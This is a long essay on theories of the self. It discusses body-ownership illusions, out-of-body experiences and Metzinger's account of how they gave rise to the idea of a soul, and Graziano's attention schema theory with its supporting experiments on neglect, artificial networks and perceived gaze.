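Gallagher and Daly (2018), in *Dynamical Relations in the Self-Pattern*, reject the assumption made so far that the self-model is in the brain. They argue that a self is a pattern of many interacting features, including bodily processes, emotions, habits, relationships and the stories people tell about themselves. In their view, brain activity contributes to the pattern but does not produce it alone. They point out that scientists have found no area of the brain that is active only when people think about or experience themselves.

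Karl Friston proposes that an organism is a model of its environment and doesn't merely have one. A body's structure reflects the world it lives in, as a fish's shape reflects the resistance of water. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* raises the related question of whether the body's form could itself count as a prior belief that guides inference. Newen adds that a person's practical sense of how far they can reach or whether they will fit through a gap depends on their actual limbs as well as their brain activity.

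The self-model hypothesis requires a representation that can be inaccurate about the organism it belongs to, and phantom limbs show that brains contain such representations. If the whole organism is the self-model, it is hard to see how the model could leave out the body, but this objection uses "model" in a different sense. A fish's shape fits the water, but it doesn't represent the fish as anything, so it can't misrepresent the fish.

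Gallagher and Daly quote Friston as saying that an organism exists only if it is a "veridical", or truthful, model of its environment. That cannot require every part of the model to be true. According to Limanowski and Blankenburg, the brain adopts a false model in the rubber hand illusion because that model accounts for the sensory signals better. As Gallagher and Daly observe, a person can correct that model by moving the hand, but no such movement would correct a mistaken idea of what the self is made of.

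The objection succeeds against a narrower claim, that a brain could produce the whole experienced self regardless of its body and surroundings. The brain gets much of the evidence for its model from touch, reflexes and movement, and much of a person's story about themselves comes from other people. The resulting model could still mislead people about how they are related to their bodies.

### Where the illusions leave the self

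The body illusions are most relevant to the belief that the self is somewhere other than the body. In both 2007 experiments, people felt that they were, at least partly, somewhere their bodies were not.

These illusions bear less directly on the belief that the self is a distinct thing that owns the body. A person can come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs and that their real hand is less so, which shows that the feeling of ownership depends on an inference that can go wrong. But the person already experiences themselves as an owner before the illusion begins, and the illusion changes only what they feel they own. It therefore does not explain why people experience themselves as owners. Cases of depersonalisation, discussed in a later section, bear more directly on that question.

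The illusions don't support the idea that the self is non-physical or could exist without a body. When people seem to have moved, they always seem to have moved with a body. Lenggenhager's participants felt drawn to a figure whose back someone was stroking. Ehrsson's participants felt a rod touch a chest that seemed to be below the cameras. Coppi, Jensen and Ehrsson (2025) report in *Feeling pain from a rubber hand* that even pain can shift this way. When they used a laser to cause pain in the hidden hand, people felt it closer to the rubber one.

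Only a different kind of experience would suggest a self with no body at all. Limanowski notes that Metzinger has proposed some candidates, including certain out-of-body experiences and dreams in which the dreamer has no body but still has a sense of being a self.

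## Out-of-body experiences and the idea of a soul

The Swiss biochemist Ernst Waelti woke at about three o'clock one morning and could not move. Frightened, he used all his will-power to try to roll onto his side. He felt "something that was me, my whole consciousness including all of its sensations" roll over, while his ordinary body stayed still in the bed. He felt himself fall to the floor and was astonished that he felt no bump. He noted that in his ordinary body he would have hit his head on the bedside table. He still seemed to have a body, made of a mixture of gas and liquid. Then he panicked, and with a sudden jolt he regained control of his ordinary body.

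On another night, Waelti tried to move his hands into a more comfortable position and found he was paralysed. His physical hands felt like stiff gloves, and he drew a second pair of hands out of them. The rest of him followed, head first, and he floated easily across the bed. He was delighted until he became afraid of losing his physical body, and the fear brought him back into it.

Metzinger (2005), in *Out-of-Body Experiences as the Origin of the Concept of a "Soul"*, quotes both reports and argues that experiences like Waelti's gave people the idea of a soul. Such experiences are a more plausible source of the idea than full-body illusions in the laboratory, because Lenggenhager's healthy participants did not report overt disembodiment, as *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* points out.

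Waelti's out-of-body experiences began with paralysis, but many others do not. People have had them during accidents, operations and long runs, and while relaxing or meditating. Blackmore (1983) writes in *Are Out-of-Body Experiences Evidence for Survival?* that even a minute is fairly long for such an experience, and that the people who have them are not unusual in any obvious way.

### Two models of one person

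On Metzinger's analysis, a person having an out-of-body experience has two self-models at once. One depicts the body on the bed, usually as seen from above. The person recognises this body as their own but experiences it as an object in the room. The other depicts the person who is looking. It includes feelings of posture and movement but little feeling of weight, and it represents the self from which attention is directed. Because both models belong to one scene, the person seems to be looking at their own body from a distance.

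Metzinger argues that people feel located wherever they seem to be attending and thinking, and that moving the body matters less to this feeling. One marathon runner, for example, felt that she was above the treetops and could see her body still running below. Metzinger suggests that the experience of directing one's attention may be the core of being a self.

Some patients do not fit this rule neatly. Blanke, Landis and colleagues (2004), in *Out-of-body experience and autoscopy of neurological origin*, describe a woman with epilepsy who, during seizures, saw herself from behind while also seeing the wall in front of her. When they asked where she was, she replied, "I am at both positions at the same time." Psychiatrists call this heautoscopy. Reis, Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *The Double Within*, distinguish it from autoscopy, in which people see a double but can tell that they are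 not the double. Metzinger's rule may hold for out-of-body experiences, but a person with two self-models does not always settle on one.

The scene often mixes accurate and invented details. One patient saw his body in the clothes he was wearing but with neatly combed hair, even when he knew his hair was a mess. A woman who collapsed in a department store during a seizure felt she was floating just below the ceiling, where she watched her body jerking and heard her boss tell someone to clock her out. Then she was in space, looking at the Earth, and when she looked down she had no legs. Such experiences are usually transparent, so people take them for reality, although some say they felt awake inside a dream.

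### With and without a second body

Metzinger treats Waelti's light second body as typical. He says out-of-body experiences are not states of disembodiment, because the person always seems to be somewhere, even if only as a point from which they direct their attention. But he also mentions people who felt they were a ball of light or in no body at all.

Metzinger does not say how many people feel a second body, but the surveys Blackmore cites suggest that Waelti was unusual. Only about 20% of people who have had an out-of-body experience report another body, and most seem to have been "just a point or blob". Most people feel that they have a position in space but not a second body, so Metzinger's claim is right about location and probably wrong about bodies.

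In some out-of-body experiences, people seem to look down from the ceiling as a mere point, whereas people who felt that they had moved in the laboratory illusions always seemed to have moved with a body. The difference is important because feeling like a point without a body gives someone a reason, though not a good one, to think that they could exist without a body.

### Losing track of the body

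*Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions* (Blanke, Ortigue and Landis, 2002) describes how doctors in Geneva caused an out-of-body experience with an electric current. They had placed electrodes on the surface of a woman's brain to find the source of her epilepsy. When they stimulated the right angular gyrus, a fold of the cortex above and behind the ear, she said she was at the ceiling, about two metres above the bed, looking down at her legs. This happened all three times they applied a current of 3.5 milliamps. It surprised her, because she had never had such an experience before, even during seizures. Stimulating the same site also made her arm and legs seem to change and her whole body seem to move.

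She was also one of the six patients in the 2004 study. Only three of the six had out-of-body experiences. The others saw doubles of themselves without feeling that they had left their bodies. Blanke and colleagues located damage or abnormal activity in five of the patients. It centred on the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which includes part of the angular gyrus. Of the three patients with out-of-body experiences, two had the damage or abnormal activity on the right side and one had it on the left.

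Blanke and colleagues propose that two processes fail in this area at once. The brain normally combines touch, vision and the sense of where the limbs are into one representation of the body. If these signals conflict and the brain cannot discard any of them, it may form two representations, and the person then sees their body in one place while feeling it in another. The brain also normally matches vision with signals from the organs of balance, which register the head's tilt and movement. If this matching fails too, the person seems to be looking from somewhere else, typically above and facing the opposite way.

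The patients' symptoms fit this proposal. All three who had out-of-body experiences felt they were floating or flying. Another patient, who saw a flat image of herself as if in a mirror but never felt she had left her body, had no unusual sensations of balance. Some patients saw only part of their own body or felt a limb shorten or bend, as one would expect if the brain's representation of the body were breaking down. The sense of facing down at the bed while lying on one's back also resembles the upside-down feeling that astronauts can have in weightlessness.

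Blanke and colleagues call their account speculation, and it rests on three out-of-body cases. They note that damage to the brain's balance system usually causes no out-of-body experience, so such damage cannot be enough by itself. Epilepsy can also reorganise the cortex, so these patients' brains may not work like other people's.

*Visualizing Out-of-Body Experience in the Brain* (De Ridder, Van Laere and colleagues, 2007) describes a later case that did not involve epilepsy. The researchers implanted electrodes in a 63-year-old man to try to relieve his tinnitus. The current did not stop the ringing, but at one setting it made him feel that he was about 50 centimetres behind his body and to the left. Two other settings did not have this effect. The feeling lasted 17 seconds on average, long enough for a brain scan, which showed increased activity at the right temporo-parietal junction.

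This man never saw his body from outside and still saw the room from where his eyes were, so people can feel outside their bodies without seeing them from outside. The case is also a problem for Metzinger's rule, because the man was attending to a room he saw from inside his head, yet he felt that he was half a metre behind his head. *A causal role for the right angular gyrus in self-location* reports that stimulating this area changed healthy volunteers' sense of where they were, compared with sham stimulation.

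The anterior precuneus, which lies between the two hemispheres towards the back of the head, is also involved. In *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023), stimulating it produced dissociative changes in all nine patients. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self*, they felt dizzy, unfocused, afloat or detached from themselves, and some compared the feeling to taking psychedelic drugs. Medical Xpress (2023) adds that patients had a pleasant sense of floating or an unpleasant sense of falling, depending on which side of the brain was stimulated. Josef Parvizi, the neurologist who ran the study, said he had no idea why the side made a difference.

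These feelings seem closer to depersonalisation than to Waelti's experience of flying across the bedroom, because people with depersonalisation do not feel that they are somewhere else. Henrik Ehrsson, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, pointed out that it relied on what patients said, and he called for behavioural tests too.

*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) has since combined 18 years of such work, covering 660 sites in the precuneus and neighbouring cingulate cortex of 63 people. Sites only millimetres apart could have quite different effects, and many sites had none. Whether a site produced a bodily experience depended heavily on its connections to the posterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. Patients hardly ever reported anything on sham trials, so it is unlikely that they were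 just saying what the doctors expected. The sense of being in one's body therefore probably depends on a network that includes the temporo-parietal junction.

Recent reviews still explain out-of-body experiences much as Blanke and colleagues did. *Body in memory* links them to failures to combine information from the senses and to altered signals from the organs of balance. *Human self and Neurosurgery* (Al Awadhi, Kiss-Bodolay and colleagues, 2025), which Blanke co-wrote, gives the temporo-parietal junction a key role in the sense of where one is. However, *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* warns that researchers in this field have little causal evidence and rely mostly on correlations.

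### The view from the ceiling

A failure to combine the senses may explain why people feel that they have left their bodies. It does not explain how they seem to see a detailed room from outside their bodies. The psychologist Susan Blackmore thinks they imagine this view of the room.

Her interest began with an experience of her own in a friend's college room in Oxford in 1970. She was very tired and had taken a little cannabis when a friend asked where she was. As she struggled to answer, she found herself looking down from the ceiling at her own mouth opening and closing. She spent more than two hours exploring this state and telling her friends about it.

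In Blackmore's theory, the brain constantly builds a model of the surroundings as seen from inside the head, and the senses keep that viewpoint in place. When the senses supply very little, as when someone is half asleep or badly injured, the brain relies more on memory. Many people remember places as if from above, because that gives the best overall view. The person then experiences the remembered room from near the ceiling, and it seems real because they have no better model to compare it with.

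The theory explains several odd features of the experience. People often travel in jumps from one landmark to another, as they can when imagining a familiar route. They see doors or chimneys that are not there. The experience tends to end abruptly, which makes sense if the normal viewpoint takes over as soon as the senses recover. Blackmore predicted that people who had had out-of-body experiences would be more likely than others to have seemed to see with their eyes closed, and a survey supported this. However, their mental imagery is no more vivid than other people's, contrary to another natural prediction.

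Harvey Irwin, also a psychologist, emphasizes attention more. He proposes that people lose touch with their bodily sensations, either because the sensations fade or because they stop noticing them. Their brains then fill in the feeling of having a body to match a visual scene drawn from memory. The finding that people who have had an out-of-body experience become absorbed more easily in what they are doing gives his account some support. Both psychological theories are compatible with the neurological one, because missing or conflicting signals could stop the brain from placing the viewpoint in the head, while memory and imagination supply the view.

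If the view from the ceiling comes from memory, people should not be able to learn anything new from it. In the 1960s, the psychologist Charles Tart tested this by putting a five-digit number on a shelf above the beds of people who said they could leave their bodies. A young woman known as Miss Z reported the number correctly on her fourth attempt. But the number was in the same room, so she may have seen it with her eyes. By 1983, nobody had matched her result. Blackmore reviewed this and later experiments and concluded that researchers had not found out-of-body vision.

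### From the experience to the soul

The Hebrew *ruach*, the Greek *pneuma* and the Latin *spiritus* all referred to a breath of life. Metzinger calls the idea behind such words the "proto-concept of mind". It is the idea of something that takes up space but is finer than flesh, keeps the body alive, and leaves it during unconsciousness and after death. Waelti's second body, made of gas and liquid, would fit this description well.

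Metzinger thinks the resemblance exists because people in every culture have had out-of-body experiences, which any human brain can produce under the right conditions. They could not recognise the experience as a model made by the brain, so they took it for what it seemed to be. Once they had language, they could tell others. A woman who knew nothing about brains and had seemed to see her own body from above had some reason to conclude that she could exist apart from it. Metzinger calls this a "highly rational" belief for early human beings, and he accepts that explaining it does not rule out souls.

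Theories based on what the self-model leaves out need a further inference to get from the omission to a separate self. The soul hypothesis does not, because in an out-of-body experience the self and the body already appear as two things in two places. The experience suggests that the self is distinct from the body and can be located outside it, which makes it easy to conclude that the self could survive without the body. But it does not suggest that the self is non-physical, since Waelti felt that he was made of something even when he felt that he had left his body.

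### Do the experiences change what people believe?

According to Metzinger, someone who has had an out-of-body experience will find it "almost impossible not to become an ontological dualist". In *Out-of-body experiences, and what they tell us about our selves* (2015), Blackmore confirms that she became one. She has since given up dualism and now thinks such experiences may help explain why people believe in it.

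Surveys suggest that many others change their minds too. Metzinger cites a 1979 study by Karlis Osis in which 73% of respondents said their attitude to life after death had changed and 67% said they feared death less. In a 1984 study by Glen Gabbard and Stuart Twemlow, 66% said they had come to believe in life after death. These figures depend on people's own accounts of how they had changed, since nobody had asked about their beliefs beforehand. People deeply affected by the experience may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it.

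*A Virtual Out-of-Body Experience Reduces Fear of Death* (Bourdin, Barberia and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of an earlier survey by Twemlow and Gabbard that did include a comparison group. Of 339 respondents who had had an out-of-body experience, 63% said it had strengthened their belief in life after death, compared with 32% of 81 people who were interested in such experiences but had never had one. Interest in the subject may therefore account for part of the effect, though probably not all of it.

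Other unusual experiences seem to have similar effects. In *Comparison of psychedelic and near-death or other non-ordinary experiences in changing attitudes*, about 90% of people said that they feared death less afterwards, whether or not the experience involved a drug. But the survey covered experiences that had lastingly changed people's attitudes to death, so the high figure is unsurprising.

Bourdin and colleagues tried to induce out-of-body experiences in virtual reality. They gave 32 female students headsets that showed each woman a virtual body in place of her own. It moved when she moved, and when virtual balls struck it, she felt vibrations on her wrists and ankles. Then her view rose towards the ceiling until she was looking down at the virtual body from behind. For half of the women, the body below lay motionless, and the balls struck the space around their new viewpoint. For the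 other half, the body kept moving with them and the balls kept hitting it. Both groups reported feeling out of their bodies, but the second group felt more connected to the body they had left.

Afterwards, all the women answered seven questions about fear of death, scored from 7 to 35 in total. The estimated average was between 17.7 and 21.0 for those whose virtual body had stopped responding, and between 21.3 and 24.5 for the others. The difference was clearest for worry about never thinking or experiencing anything again, and weakest for worry about the body disintegrating. One would expect this pattern if the women in the first group had begun to feel that their minds could exist without their bodies.

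However, the experiment had only 16 women in each group, and the researchers measured fear of death only once, at the end, so the groups might have differed from the start. Bourdin and colleagues also did not ask whether the women believed in life after death. They suggest that the women learned "implicitly" that consciousness can exist outside the body, without necessarily coming to believe it. The scores are consistent with this, but they show only a difference in fear. In *Virtual mortality and near-death experience after a prolonged exposure*, Barberia, Oliva and colleagues (2018) extended the method to a simulated near-death experience and report that it may change people's attitudes to life. The evidence that out-of-body experiences change beliefs about survival still comes mainly from people's recollections.

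### Objections to the soul hypothesis

Metzinger reports that about 10% of the general population and 25% of students have had an out-of-body experience. Belief in life after death is much more common in most places, so most believers cannot have acquired it from an out-of-body experience of their own. Metzinger can reply that they acquired it from hearing about other people's experiences. If one adult in ten has had such an experience, a band of thirty adults has a 96% chance of including at least one who has (1 − 0.9³⁰), and one person who tells the story well may be enough to spread the belief.

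But listeners also had to find the story believable. People often hear about strange dreams without concluding that the events happened. If they readily accepted that a neighbour had left her body, they may already have thought of minds as distinct from bodies, as Bloom and Berent propose. Out-of-body experiences would then have made vivid an idea that people already found natural. The five-year-olds who doubted that a machine could copy a hamster's memories had presumably not learned to doubt it from an out-of-body experience. A capacity that all humans share also cannot explain why belief in life after death is so much more common in Indonesia than in Japan.

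Breath is another possible source of the idea of a soul, as the ancient words for the soul suggest. Someone who had never had an out-of-body experience could watch a person die, see the breathing stop, and conclude that the breath had been keeping the person alive and had now gone.

A different objection is that belief in the soul may shape the experience, or at least the report of it. During her own experience, Blackmore saw a silver cord connecting her to her body, as occult writers describe, but fewer than 5% of people report anything like it. She wondered whether she saw the cord because she expected to. Metzinger accepts that culture influences people's reports but thinks the core of the experience is the same everywhere. The stimulation studies support him by showing that people can feel outside their bodies without expecting to. The woman in Geneva was not expecting to find herself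 at the ceiling, and the man with tinnitus wanted only to be rid of the noise.

Blackmore's figures are more of a problem for the hypothesis. She uses them against occultists who believe that an "astral body" leaves the physical one, since most people who have out-of-body experiences do not seem to have a second body during them. Metzinger does not believe in astral bodies either, but he says that the traditional idea of a subtle body came from accurate reports of these experiences. If most people felt that they were only a point, it is not clear why so many traditions describe the soul as a body. Perhaps the rarer experiences of having a second body were retold more often because they made better stories.

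A subtle body is very different from Descartes's mind, which needs no place to exist. Metzinger replies that the concept of mind became more abstract over time. Greek thinkers of the sixth century BC thought of *pneuma* as a kind of air. For the Neoplatonists, it was a halo that surrounded the soul and protected it from contact with matter. Christian philosophers no longer treated *pneuma* as part of nature, and by Hegel's time, in the nineteenth century, mind was no longer thought to have any properties in space or time.

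This history shows how an airy double could have developed into an immaterial mind, but not why philosophers kept removing its physical features. Out-of-body experiences can hardly be the reason, because people who have them almost always feel that they are located somewhere. The philosophers had their own arguments, and those of Descartes and Ibn Sina do not depend on anyone having felt outside their body.

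## The brain's simplified model of attention

Someone who feels they are floating near the ceiling still feels like an object in a particular place. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory tries to explain a more abstract belief, that people contain something nonphysical, by tracing it to the brain's model of its own attention.

### From attention to an inner essence

At any moment, a brain receives many more signals than it can act on. The signals compete, and some grow stronger and suppress the others. When someone looks at an apple on a cluttered table, the signals about the apple gain strength, so they have more effect on what the person remembers, decides and does. Graziano uses "attention" to mean this process. People can attend in the same way to a sound, a memory or an emotion.

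A loud bang captures attention, but people can also direct it, for example by going on reading while others talk. Graziano argues that a brain can control attention well only if it has a model of it, which he calls the attention schema. When someone attends to an apple, the visual system represents the apple, while the attention schema represents only the act of attending, including how intense it is, how widely it spreads, where it is likely to move next and how it will affect memory and action.

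The model leaves out neurons, synapses and competing signals because the brain doesn't need information about them to control attention. People can think about some of what remains, and can put some of those thoughts into words. So when they describe looking at the apple, they describe something inside them that takes hold of it and lets them understand, remember and reach for it. As Graziano (2019) explains in *Attributing Awareness to Others*, they find no weight, colour, hardness or working parts in this thing. It seems to have only a rough location inside the body and a power to make things happen. Graziano thinks this is what people call conscious experience.

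The theory applies to perception as well as to the opinions people form when they reflect. In *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (2022), Graziano proposes that when a person attends to an apple, the brain attaches "experienceness" to it as automatically as it attaches redness and roundness. If the person stops attending to the apple, the experienceness disappears from the brain's model.

The claim "I am aware of the apple" draws on a model of the person, a model of the apple, and the attention schema, which supplies the "am aware of". The schema plays much the same part as Metzinger's arrow from the self to the object. Graziano adds a programme of experiments and a reason why a brain would need such a representation.

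### Two principles

Graziano derives his general approach from two principles. The first is that "information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain". A man can insist that an apple is in front of him when none is, but only if his brain contains information that depicts an apple. Likewise, people can claim to have experience only if their brains contain information that depicts them as having it.

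According to the second principle, the brain's models are never accurate. The visual system represents white light as bright and colourless, although white light is a mixture of many wavelengths. Before Newton, people widely believed that white light was pure. Nobody now has to explain how nature purifies it, because white light was pure only in the brain's model. Graziano argues that scientists likewise do not have to explain how a brain produces a non-physical essence.

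Graziano compares the attention schema to the body schema, which helps people control their own bodies, understand how other people's bodies are arranged, and say with their eyes closed where their arms are. *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) contrasts the arm with the flow of blood in the brain. That flow is just as real, but the brain seems to have no model of it that thought can reach, so nobody can report on it by looking inward. For a person to know about something they have, the brain must therefore represent it.

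Graziano's two principles leave a good deal open, although he says they leave no "wiggle room". The first does not settle how the information got into the brain. People might have learned at church that the mind is immaterial, or concluded it from an argument, as Descartes did. The second implies that people's idea of experience is wrong in some respect, but not in which, just as a street map can show every road at the wrong width and still correctly place the church north of the river. To explain the belief in something non-physical, Graziano needs evidence that the brain models attention, and a reason to think that this model causes that particular mistake.

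### Awareness and control

If awareness comes from a model of attention, the two should usually occur together, but one should sometimes occur without the other, just as people can still feel an arm that has been amputated. People who are attending to one thing often fail to notice another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. But a very faint stimulus can draw a person's attention, and the person may even respond to it, while reporting no awareness of it.

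The theory also predicts that if the brain attends to something but fails to model that attention, the person should be unaware of the thing and have trouble controlling attention to it. Graziano cites several experiments consistent with this. When people were not conscious of a visual stimulus, it still attracted their attention, but they could not keep attending to it when it mattered for their task, suppress their attention to it when it was a distraction, or learn to shift their attention away from it in a particular direction.

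These results show that awareness and control of attention fail together, but not that a missing model is the cause. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness may also be too weak to reach the processes that direct attention. Global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes widely available to its other systems, would also predict that the two fail together.

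Brain damage can produce a similar combination on a larger scale. In hemispatial neglect, people lose awareness of one side of space and can hardly direct their attention there. Things on that side can still influence their behaviour and produce a normal first response in the sensory areas of the brain. According to Graziano, the most severe neglect follows damage to the right temporo-parietal junction. The same region becomes more active when people work out what someone else is attending to, so he suggests it helps build the attention schema.

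Neglect would be strong evidence for the theory if patients clearly still attended to things on the affected side without being aware of them. Graziano says only that these things probably attract some attention. If they attract too little, damage to attention itself could explain the loss of both attention and awareness. The region also has other functions. Blanke and colleagues connected it with out-of-body experiences, and Graziano presumes that its network does many complex things.

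### Why attention?

The most common complaint in a set of journal commentaries on the theory, published in 2020, was that it singles out attention. Frankish and Metzinger were among those who raised it. Brains also remember, decide and imagine, so a brain might have a wider "mind schema", or, as Frankish suggested, a model of its own responses.

Graziano agrees that the brain must model many aspects of itself, but he wants to explain what a pain, a memory and the sight of an apple have in common when a person is conscious of them. He argues that only attention rises and falls with awareness. Memory and emotion don't, because people can be aware without either. He compares the attention schema to a car's spark plugs, which are important but aren't the whole engine.

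Other commentators doubted that awareness follows attention so closely, since people who stare at one object are still aware of others at the edge of their vision. Graziano replies that attention can spread without the eyes moving, so some of it has probably reached those objects too. This is plausible, and psychologists can measure this covert attention. But if the only evidence that someone is attending to an object is their awareness of it, the example can't test the theory.

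In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) moves somewhat closer to the critics' position. He argues that attention, the global workspace and the integration of information may all be partial descriptions of the brain's deep and selective processing of information, and that this processing is what the brain models. The change makes little difference to the explanation of why people believe in something non-physical, because a model of memory or of the whole mind would leave out neurons just as a model of attention does.

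### Networks with and without a schema

Researchers can't remove a person's attention schema and leave everything else intact, but they can build artificial networks with and without one. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano reported on networks that had to control a simple form of visual attention. The networks could do this only if they had a model of that attention. Graziano argues that since people control attention well, they must have such a model too. The result doesn't establish this, because one kind of system may need a model to do what another can do without one. For the same reason, Conant and Ashby's theorem does not prove that every creature has a self-model.

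In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Farrell, Ziman and Graziano studied the social side of the theory. They used transformers, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, in which "attention" means giving some parts of the input more influence than others. The networks learned to sort photographs, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. Some also learned to predict their own attention as they sorted. Farrell and colleagues then gave each network records of another network's attention, half of them scrambled, and trained it to tell which were scrambled.

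Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was 53% when neither network had an attention schema, 55% when only the judging network had one, 71% when only the network that produced the records had one, and 81% when both did. The schema therefore helped networks judge attention, but it did much more to make a network's own attention easier to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network becomes more regular when it has to predict itself. In another experiment, pairs of networks earned a shared reward for colouring in a picture without overlapping. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did.

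The schema did not make the networks better at sorting photographs, so its benefits did not come just from a more complex design. The study suggests that a model of attention could help social animals cooperate, but it gives no sign that such a model would depict attention as immaterial. The networks' schema predicts a pattern of numbers and contains nothing about the chips that run the calculations, yet there is no reason to say it depicts anything immaterial. Graziano could reply that these networks, unlike people, had no further system for thinking and talking about the schema's contents. If so, part of the explanation must lie in what such a system does with the model.

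### Beams from the eyes

Graziano thinks people also use an attention schema to track what others are attending to, and this has let researchers study what such a model depicts. In *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, Guterstam, Kean and colleagues (2018) showed participants an upright paper tube with a man's face in profile to one side of it. Participants tilted a line to show how far the tube could lean before it fell over. If people unconsciously treat a gaze as a push, they should think the tube can lean further towards the face, because the push would help to hold it up.

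The 147 participants in the online experiment responded as if the man's gaze pushed the tube away from him. When his eyes were open, they let the tube lean 0.64 degrees further towards him than away from him. When he wore a blindfold, the difference was 0.15 degrees, not reliably different from zero. The imagined force would be about a hundredth of a newton, like a barely noticeable breeze.

Three smaller laboratory experiments followed. In the first, the bias was 0.67 degrees when the man faced the tube, and it disappeared when he faced away. In the next, two groups of 15 people saw the same pictures. The bias was 0.63 degrees in the group who believed he was looking at the tube and 0.12 degrees in the group who believed he was looking past it at a wall. The bias also fell to 0.11 degrees among 17 people who thought the tubes were concrete and weighed more than ten pounds, as expected if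 the imagined push is weak.

The pattern is striking, but the statistics are less convincing. Guterstam and colleagues compared each condition with zero rather than with the other conditions. In the experiment with the wall, the two groups differed by about half a degree, roughly the standard error of that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

Later studies used the motion aftereffect, in which people who have watched a waterfall for a while see the rocks beside it drift upwards. If the brain represents a gaze as something that moves towards its object, seeing someone look at an object should have a similar effect. Guterstam and Graziano (2020), in *Implied motion as a possible mechanism for encoding other people's attention*, found that after seeing a picture of a face looking at an object, people were slower to detect motion in the direction of the gaze.

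Renet, Randall and Guterstam (2024), in *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze*, tested whether a gaze also changes which way things seem to move. People saw a drawing of a face looking at a tree for a second and a half. They then saw a cloud of dots and said whether the dots were drifting left or right. The dots seemed evenly balanced when 1.18% of them were moving together in the direction of the gaze. The researchers found no reliable shift when the face looked away from the tree, and this time they compared the two conditions directly and found a reliable difference.

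In *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze* (2026), Renet, Löfström and colleagues showed the dots at five heights. The shift was 1.36% on the line of sight and 0.96% just above it, but only the first was reliable after a correction for multiple tests. When the face wore a blindfold, no shift was reliable. However, the shift on the line of sight was still 0.55%, and the difference between that and 1.36% is only about one and a half standard errors.

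Both of these studies excluded nearly half of their participants, mostly for being unable to see which way the dots were moving even in the easiest trials. Guterstam co-wrote all the eye-beam studies described here, so replications by other groups would strengthen the evidence considerably.

Brain imaging gives some further support. In *Other People's Gaze Encoded as Implied Motion in the Human Brain* (2020), Guterstam, Wilterson and colleagues scanned 32 people and compared their responses to faces with open and covered eyes. The response to a gaze resembled the response to real movement in the temporo-parietal junction and in a part of the visual cortex that processes motion. Graziano also describes an experiment in which researchers added motion from a face to an object, too faint for people to notice. The motion affected people's judgments of which face was paying more attention to the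 object, so the motion signal may help people keep track of one another's attention.

*The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, a paper from outside the group, points out that on Graziano's account the imagined force in the tube experiment should always be a push. It suggests that variations on the experiment could test this against a rival explanation.

### Leaving out and getting wrong

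The evidence about awareness, neglect and artificial networks concerns whether brains model attention and what the model is for. Only the eye-beam studies show anything specific about how the model depicts attention, and they suggest that it depicts attention as something physical. The imagined beam moves along a line and can help to hold up a paper tube. If people model their own attention in the same way, they should think of the mind as a kind of fluid or energy, which is closer to the ancient *pneuma* than to Descartes's immaterial mind.

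Graziano and his colleagues partly accept this. In *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (2019), they propose that people automatically represent a mind as a fluid-like substance that experiences things, can flow out of the body and can act on the world. Scientists tested the last two properties and ruled them out. Around 1900, for example, psychologists showed that people cannot feel a stare. Experience has no such outward effect to test, so belief in it survived. This history is plausible and resembles Metzinger's account of how the soul lost its physical properties. But it implies that people came to think of the mind as non-physical partly because science ruled out the physical properties they once gave it, and not only because of what the model leaves out.

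The studies also show that an automatic model need not produce a matching belief. Of the 656 people who gave Guterstam and colleagues a clear answer about how vision works, only 5% thought anything leaves the eyes. Graziano suggests that the motion signal evolved to be too weak to notice, whereas people's thoughts about awareness draw directly on the attention schema. Even so, few people in his own survey described consciousness as mystical.

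Graziano explains the belief in something non-physical mainly by missing detail. He writes that the model depicts something "ethereal" because the brain has stripped out the physical details. But this has the same problem as Metzinger's theory, because leaving out a feature is different from depicting its absence. For example, the body schema contains no information about bones or muscle attachments, but this doesn't lead people to believe that their arms have no bones.

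In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano imagines a man called Bob who closes his eyes and describes his arm. When a sceptical scientist asks about the muscles, blood vessels and bones, Bob answers that he doesn't know about them by introspection, which is the right answer if his model of the arm leaves them out. Yet when Bob describes his experience, he says that it has no obvious physical moving parts. Graziano's theory has to explain why Bob treats missing information about his arm as ignorance, but treats missing information about his experience as a discovery about the experience itself.

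Part of the answer may be that Bob can look at his arm or read an anatomy book, whereas until recently nobody had any source of information about attention other than the attention schema. Metzinger's idea of transparency could explain the rest. Someone who looks into a room and sees no chair concludes that there is no chair, but someone who knows they are looking at a rough sketch of the room does not. If people take the attention schema for attention itself, they will conclude that attention has no parts because the schema shows none, and the mistake will be in their inference rather than in the schema.

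Graziano could answer that the brain's model of attention is wrong, just as the visual system's model of white light is wrong. But the visual system represents white as having little or no colour, which is different from lacking information about its colour. For the comparison to work, the attention schema would have to represent attention as having no parts or no weight, rather than just leave those properties out. None of the experiments tests whether it does, and it is hard to see how such information would help a brain to control attention.

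Graziano's views about animals also suggest that thought adds something to what the attention schema provides. He believes that most mammals and birds have a schema, because they too can direct their attention. Dennett, in his commentary, doubted that dogs need one. If Graziano is right, the schema gives a dog some simple sense of being aware, but only humans have developed ideas about ghosts and souls.

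The theory also has trouble explaining why people treat some mental states as more bodily than others. Cruz and Mata found that people attribute a state to the soul more readily when they associate it with first-person experience. Strongly felt states hold a lot of attention, which might seem to explain this finding. But hunger can hold attention as firmly as love does, and people in Hoogeveen and colleagues' study were far more willing to say that a dead woman still loved her grandson than that she could be hungry. The attention schema adds the same experienceness to both states, so something else must make hunger seem more bodily, perhaps the fact that people feel it in the stomach.

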